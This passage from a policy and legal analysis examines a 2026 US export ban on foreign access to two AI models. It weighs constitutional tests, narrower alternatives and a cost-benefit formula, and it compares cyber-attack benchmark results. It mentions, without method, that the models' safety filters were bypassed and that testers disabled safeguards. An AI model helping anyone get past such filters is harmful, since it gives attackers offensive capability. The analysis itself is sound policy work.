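| Narrower measures | The ban must be the least restrictive effective measure | The ban must not burden substantially more speech than necessary |
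| What Commerce would have to prove about the filters | They would be less effective than the ban | Relying on them would leave a serious danger that justifies a restriction this broad |

Under strict scrutiny, the Amazon report would not be enough, because it shows only that the filters had a flaw. Commerce would have to compare what attackers could still get through the filters with what they could get during the ban. This would be easier than it was for the government in 2004, because nobody can get an exploit from a model that is switched off, and British testers had got partway past Fable 5's filters within days.

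Filters on home computers could also block foreign websites, which the law the Supreme Court reviewed in 2004 did not cover. Anthropic's filters have no similar advantage over a ban on Fable 5, since neither can block the answers of another company's model. But the filters do work on a foreign agent who passes as an American, while a ban limited to foreign persons would not. The Court similarly noted that minors with their own credit cards could get around the law's age checks.

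To win the case, Commerce would have to prove both that the existing filters were less effective than the ban and that no other less restrictive measure would have been enough. For example, Anthropic might have refused all questions about software security while it repaired the filter. The Canadian lawyer could then have kept using Fable 5 for the contract.

A ban would pass intermediate scrutiny more easily, but the availability of filters would still matter. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Supreme Court applied that standard to a Massachusetts law meant to prevent obstruction and harassment by keeping people at least 35 feet from the entrances of abortion clinics. The Court struck the law down because the state had not shown that it had seriously tried less intrusive methods, such as prosecuting people who blocked the doors. The Court said that ease of enforcement did not justify the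 buffer zone.

Commerce would have trouble showing a comparable effort. By the government's own account, it spent hours on one day asking Anthropic to withdraw or fix the model. In *TikTok*, officials had negotiated at length and had examined and rejected a detailed proposal. Two weeks after the directive, Commerce found that safeguards at more than 100 institutions were good enough for Mythos 5, which suggests that some narrower measures would have been workable from the start.

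Intermediate scrutiny seems slightly more likely. Lutnick restricted two models without mentioning any subject or opinion, and the government could say its concern was the damage exploits do to computers rather than what they communicate. A Texas court accepted a similar argument about export controls in an earlier Defense Distributed case in 2015. According to the legal database Midpage, the judge treated the company's gun files as speech for the purposes of the decision, but found that the State Department's controls were content-neutral because they were aimed at effects on national security, and that they survived intermediate scrutiny. An appeals court later let the result stand without deciding the First Amendment question.

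The best argument for strict scrutiny is that Commerce cannot explain the directive without referring to what the answers contain. TikTok's data collection would have been a concern whatever people posted, but Commerce would not have restricted Fable 5 if it could only translate letters. In *Playboy*, the Court was also suspicious of laws that single out particular speakers. EFF makes a related complaint about the June controls, which applied to only one company. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, a national security purpose did not lower the test to intermediate scrutiny.

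If courts choose the test by the wording of the order, Commerce could face a stricter test for blocking a few answers than for blocking all of them. An output-category control would have to name what it restricts, such as explanations of how to exploit software, so it would look content-based. The June directive restricted everything, so it looked neutral. Judges could partly avoid this odd result by treating working exploits as functional code outside the First Amendment, as the Third Circuit's approach might allow, but that would not solve the problem for written explanations.

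### Home filters and provider filters

In the 2000 and 2004 cases, the government wanted to protect children from material that adults were entitled to see. If a filter failed, a child might see a disturbing picture. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which struck down a ban on selling violent video games to minors, the Court noted that the industry's voluntary ratings already helped parents. It doubted that filling the remaining "modest gap" could be a compelling interest. A modest gap in Fable 5's filters could be far more serious if a foreign service used it to attack a power grid.

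A judge could therefore reasonably accept a much lower failure rate for home filters than for Anthropic's. But the government would still need evidence, however serious the possible attack. In *Playboy*, it had counted the homes that might be exposed without finding out what anyone had seen, and the Court objected that it had not shown the nature and extent of the risk. Commerce would similarly have to show what bypassing the filter let an attacker do that other tools did not.

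The average share of harmful pages that filtering software blocks was a sensible measure when the people trying to get around it were teenagers, but for Fable 5, a court would need to know how the filters perform against skilled teams who keep trying.

Home filters were also less restrictive because their owners controlled them. The U.S. Supreme Court stressed in 2004 that adults could see lawful material without identifying themselves, and that parents could turn the filter off. Anthropic's customers, including the security tester in Ohio, cannot turn its filters off. Anthropic's filters restrict much less than an access ban, but more than the software in the 2004 case.

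As long as Anthropic chooses what to block, the tester has no First Amendment claim, because the amendment limits the government, not private companies. That could change if officials dictate the filter's rules. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. Anthropic trained its new filter in consultation with the government while the ban was in force, and Lutnick kept the power to bring the ban back. If the government had insisted that the filter also block lawful security research, the tester could have argued that the filter was a government restriction on speech.

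## Which narrower rules could replace a ban, and when would filters be good enough?

Commerce could have chosen a narrower rule than a ban on all foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It could have restricted only particular countries or buyers, controlled only certain answers, reserved the riskiest abilities for vetted defenders, required identity checks, or published a control with technical criteria. Some of these rules work only if the company knows who its users are, and others work only if its filters recognise dangerous requests.

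### Licences for named countries or users

Lutnick could have required a licence only for users in the countries of concern already listed in the regulation he cited, and for named organisations elsewhere. Anthropic would then have checked each account's location and owner against a list, and the Canadian lawyer would have kept access to Fable 5.

This rule does not depend on filters, but it fails when users lie. R Street Institute points out that anyone can fake a location with a commercial VPN, which routes internet traffic through another country. An intelligence service can also work through an unlisted company. The rule might have added little anyway, because Anthropic's terms already excluded users in China and companies with majority Chinese ownership.

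### A rule on outputs, with a test for filters

Under an output-category control, Commerce would list a few kinds of answer, such as working exploits for unpatched flaws, and require a licence to send them to foreign persons. Under strict liability, a company would break the law whenever such an answer got past its filter. The rule would therefore need a safe harbour, a promise not to penalise a company for an occasional miss if its filters have passed a government test and it reports and repairs gaps by a deadline.

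The Just Security article partly supports this by recommending that the government give developers incentives to build strong internal controls.

In October 2026, China proposed controls on specific categories of AI technology. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. This suggests a government can at least name the categories it wants to control, but the draft covers tools and technology, and it is unclear how officials would apply it to a single chatbot answer.

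Designing the test would be harder than writing the list. Experts would need several weeks and the ability to automate their attacks. They would also need to test the actual model, since results from a similar one may not carry over. They should score each successful attack by how much it helps an attacker beyond what other available tools offer. They should also count the harmless requests that the filter blocks, because a company penalised only for harmful requests that get through has a strong incentive to block far too much.

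Anthropic promised in June to give government partners early access to its models and safeguards so they could test both before release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, would probably do this work. Rasser reports that CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations but has only about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024.

A filter that passes a test may fail later when someone invents a new bypass, so the deadline for repairs matters as much as the test. A rule with a deadline would have required Anthropic to repair the Amazon bypass by a certain date or lose its protection.

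Fable 5's filter may block an answer only after part of it has reached the user, which is too late to prevent an export. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a design that fits an output rule better. In higher-risk cases, if a classifier suspects a violation, the system may pause the answer while a larger model reviews the conversation, and then withhold it. These reviews sometimes delay answers to legitimate requests.

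### Vetted access and staged release

Anthropic offers Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, a form of vetted access. This approach still depends on good filters on Fable 5, the public version, because an attacker who can get an exploit from Fable 5 has no reason to apply for Mythos 5.

The government tried something similar with OpenAI while Fable 5 was still switched off. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked the company to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

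OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company then announced a public launch for 9 July, according to Axios. The restricted period lasted thirteen days, compared with eighteen for the June controls, and nobody lost a product they were already using.

TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* adds that the administration approved customers case by case, without disclosing its criteria. OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide on releases themselves. The law firm HSF Kramer doubts that such cooperation is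 voluntary when the government has just shown it may impose export controls at short notice. OpenAI received the government's request less than two weeks after the June directive, so it had good reason to agree.

Vetting also tends to favour large organisations. A bank has a security department that can apply for access, while the volunteer who maintains software the bank depends on may not hear about the programme. A vetted organisation can also employ a spy or lose its passwords to a hacker, and either could then use the version with fewer safeguards.

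### Identity checks

An AI company could ask for a passport and compare it with a live photograph of the user. It would have to do this for every user, including Americans, to enforce an access ban. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic updated its privacy policy during the shutdown to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the directive.

Commerce could require AI companies to check customers' passports as a condition of a licence. R Street Institute objects that the "know your customer" rules for banks come from a money-laundering law that does not apply to AI companies. That is true, but the law does not stop AI companies from making such checks.

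Identity checks would be far less intrusive if an AI company required them only of people who want high-risk help. A lawyer in Toronto could draft contracts without showing a passport, while a security tester in Ohio would have to show one, along with proof that the client had agreed to the test.

Identity checks can't establish what a user intends to do, and the AI company would have to trust its business customers to check their own users. The checks are probably most useful in support of a filter, because they make it harder for a blocked attacker to come back.

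### A published control

BIS could also publish a temporary control in the 0Y521 series. Mayer Brown suggested doing this once officials have identified the technical parameters that worry them, so that every developer would know the threshold. BIS used the series for AI in January 2020, when it added software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images and required a licence for every destination except Canada. An entry in the series lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry.

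Publishing a rule would have solved some of the problems with Lutnick's letter, which applied to one company and had no end date, but BIS would still have to decide what the control covers. If BIS listed every model above a certain score on a hacking test, it might recreate the June ban for several companies, and it would still have to show that using a hosted model is an export. The threshold would also become outdated quickly, since a score that one model reaches in June may be ordinary by December. If BIS instead listed kinds of answers, companies would depend on filters to comply.

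| Rule | Does it depend on filters? | Does it depend on knowing the user? | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for named countries or users | No | Yes | False locations and front companies |
| Output categories with a filter test | Yes | Hardly, if the filter blocks everyone | New bypasses and blocked harmless requests |
| Vetted access | Only for the public version | Yes, for the vetted partners | Small defenders left out; partners who leak |
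| Identity checks | Not by themselves | Yes | Genuine passports and shared accounts |
| Published 0Y521 control | If it lists outputs | If it lists models | Outdated thresholds |

Officials can combine these rules, and Rasser proposes matching the remedy to the problem. A narrow bypass would require a patch and monitoring. If a model gave people who misuse it moderate extra help, the company would have to narrow access and keep more detailed logs. If people could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, the government would impose temporary restrictions and controlled access. It would reserve emergency orders for acute threats. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass needed a patch. Officials would have considered it more serious, but they could have chosen controlled access before cutting off every foreign user.

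### What the ban cost, and whom it could keep out

In the June shutdown, defenders lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, gives figures for Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line. Mozilla's Firefox team fixed 271 bugs that the model had found in a single release, and by late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects. More than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless.

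Developers had patched only 97 of those 1,596 flaws, so a shutdown that only stopped people from finding new ones for eighteen days might have done little harm. But defenders also use these models to sort reports and write patches, and Krikorian says capacity for that work is scarce.

*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born, and concludes that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of the laboratories' engineers out of their own models. This conclusion overstates the ban's effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or green-card holders, whom the ban did not cover.

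Customers had built products on a service that disappeared in one evening. Legion LegalTech told the court that the loss was eroding its viability, Rasser reports. Competitors abroad saw an opportunity. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised borderless access, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. The Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Only the marketing can have been a response to the ban, because such models take far longer than a day to train, though Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the releases themselves as responses. The sales argument still applied after Lutnick withdrew the controls.

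No foreign user could get round the ban while the models were off for everyone. If Anthropic had kept serving Americans, foreigners could have used a VPN, a false identity or a borrowed account. R Street Institute notes that the directive also did nothing to stop an American from asking the question and passing on the answer. Other export rules might apply to that American if the answer contained controlled technology, but they usually would not require a licence for a finished exploit. Needing such workarounds might deter a curious teenager abroad, but probably not the military-intelligence users in Lutnick's letter.

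### What attackers can get elsewhere

A ban also achieves less if foreign attackers can get the same help from another model. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers cannot recall them, and users can remove their safeguards. Under the EAR, BIS may relax a control when foreigners can get a comparable item abroad, but Just Security notes that BIS assesses this item by item. The capabilities of foreign models change much faster than that process was designed to handle.

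In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which came out in the week of the ban, did as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

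UK AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3, a newer model from China's Moonshot, on the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench. It scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that its safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations.

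These results support the government on one point, that a ban could still have denied foreign attackers some capabilities. Anthropic showed that a Chinese model could find the particular flaws in the Amazon report, but in June no open-weight model came close to Mythos 5 overall.

That lead lasted about five months. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the new model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's own exploit test, compared with 33.3% for Kimi K3. Moonshot had removed hacking material from the training data, and a version trained with that material solved 90.5%. A Chinese company therefore has a more capable model than the public one, and Chinese intelligence might be able to get it.

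In December, UK AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (UK AISI, 2026) concludes that the two performed about equally well, though neither completed the hardest range. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, adds that the testers had disabled the safeguards on Mythos 5 but used Kimi as released, and that Kimi refused none of the tasks. Each successful run with Kimi cost about $42. Because Kimi is open-weight, a ban on foreign access to Mythos 5 would now do little to stop anyone from using AI for attacks of this kind.

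The best American models have since moved further ahead. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a well-defended network with no deliberate weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest run took five hours, and the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public in July, failed every time. A setup error gave the models more initial access than UK AISI intended.

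UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect public use. They show how much harm an attacker could do with an unfiltered GPT-6.2 Astra, but not how much an attacker could do with OpenAI's filters in place. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, an open-weight model should match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027.

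### Comparing a ban with a filter

Rozenshtein's condition for a ban was that the filters do not work well enough. A simple formula shows what "well enough" depends on. The harm that a ban prevents beyond what the filter already stops is

H × m × e × (1 − a).

- **H** is the harm that foreign users would do in a year if the model had no filter.
- **m** is the share of that harm that gets past the filter.
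- **e** is the share of the users responsible for it whom the ban would keep out.
- **a** is the share of the harm they could do anyway with help from elsewhere.

Suppose that H is 100, e is 0.6 and a is 0.5. With a strong filter that lets through 5% of the harm, the ban prevents

100 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5.

With a weak filter that lets through 80%, it prevents

100 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 24.

If a ban does 10 units of harm a year on the same scale, it is worthwhile with the weak filter but not with the strong one. All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

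The two options break even when m is 10 ÷ (100 × 0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.33. Under these assumptions, the filter is good enough if it stops at least two-thirds of the harm. This threshold measures harm rather than the number of harmful requests, because a filter can block 99% of those requests and still let through the few that do most of the damage.

Changing the other assumptions can reverse the verdict:

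| Situation | H | m | e | a | Harm prevented | Worth a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong filter | 100 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 | No |
| Someone finds a universal bypass | 100 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 24 | Yes |
| Strong filter, and no rival has the capability | 100 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0 | 3 | No |
| The same, but the capability is four times as dangerous | 400 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0 | 12 | Yes |
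| Weak filter, but rivals have nearly caught up | 100 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4.8 | No |
| Weak filter, but most attackers evade the ban | 100 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4 | No |

In this example, the benefit of the ban only doubles, from 1.5 to 3, if the model has a capability that no rival has. The verdict reverses if that capability also makes the model much more dangerous. GPT-6.2 Astra may be such a case, since Constantin reports that OpenAI rates it "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI uses that rating for models that can, for instance, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

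The formula probably overstates the ban's benefit if its inputs are averages for all foreign users. People who can get past a strong filter are more skilled than most, and also better at faking a location or recruiting an American. If the ban kept out only a tenth of them, then with the strong filter in place it would prevent 0.25 instead of 1.5.

A universal bypass need not justify a long ban either, because the company may be able to fix it. If the repair takes two weeks, a ban for that period prevents 24 × 2/52, or about 0.9, units of harm and causes 10 × 2/52, or about 0.4, so it is worthwhile. But the harm a ban causes may not shrink in proportion to its length. If a sudden shutdown, however short, also causes one unit of harm through lost trust, the total is about 1.4 and the ban does more harm than good. The company would avoid most of that harm by refusing all questions about software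 security until the repair was ready, provided that the bypass did not also defeat this broader filter.
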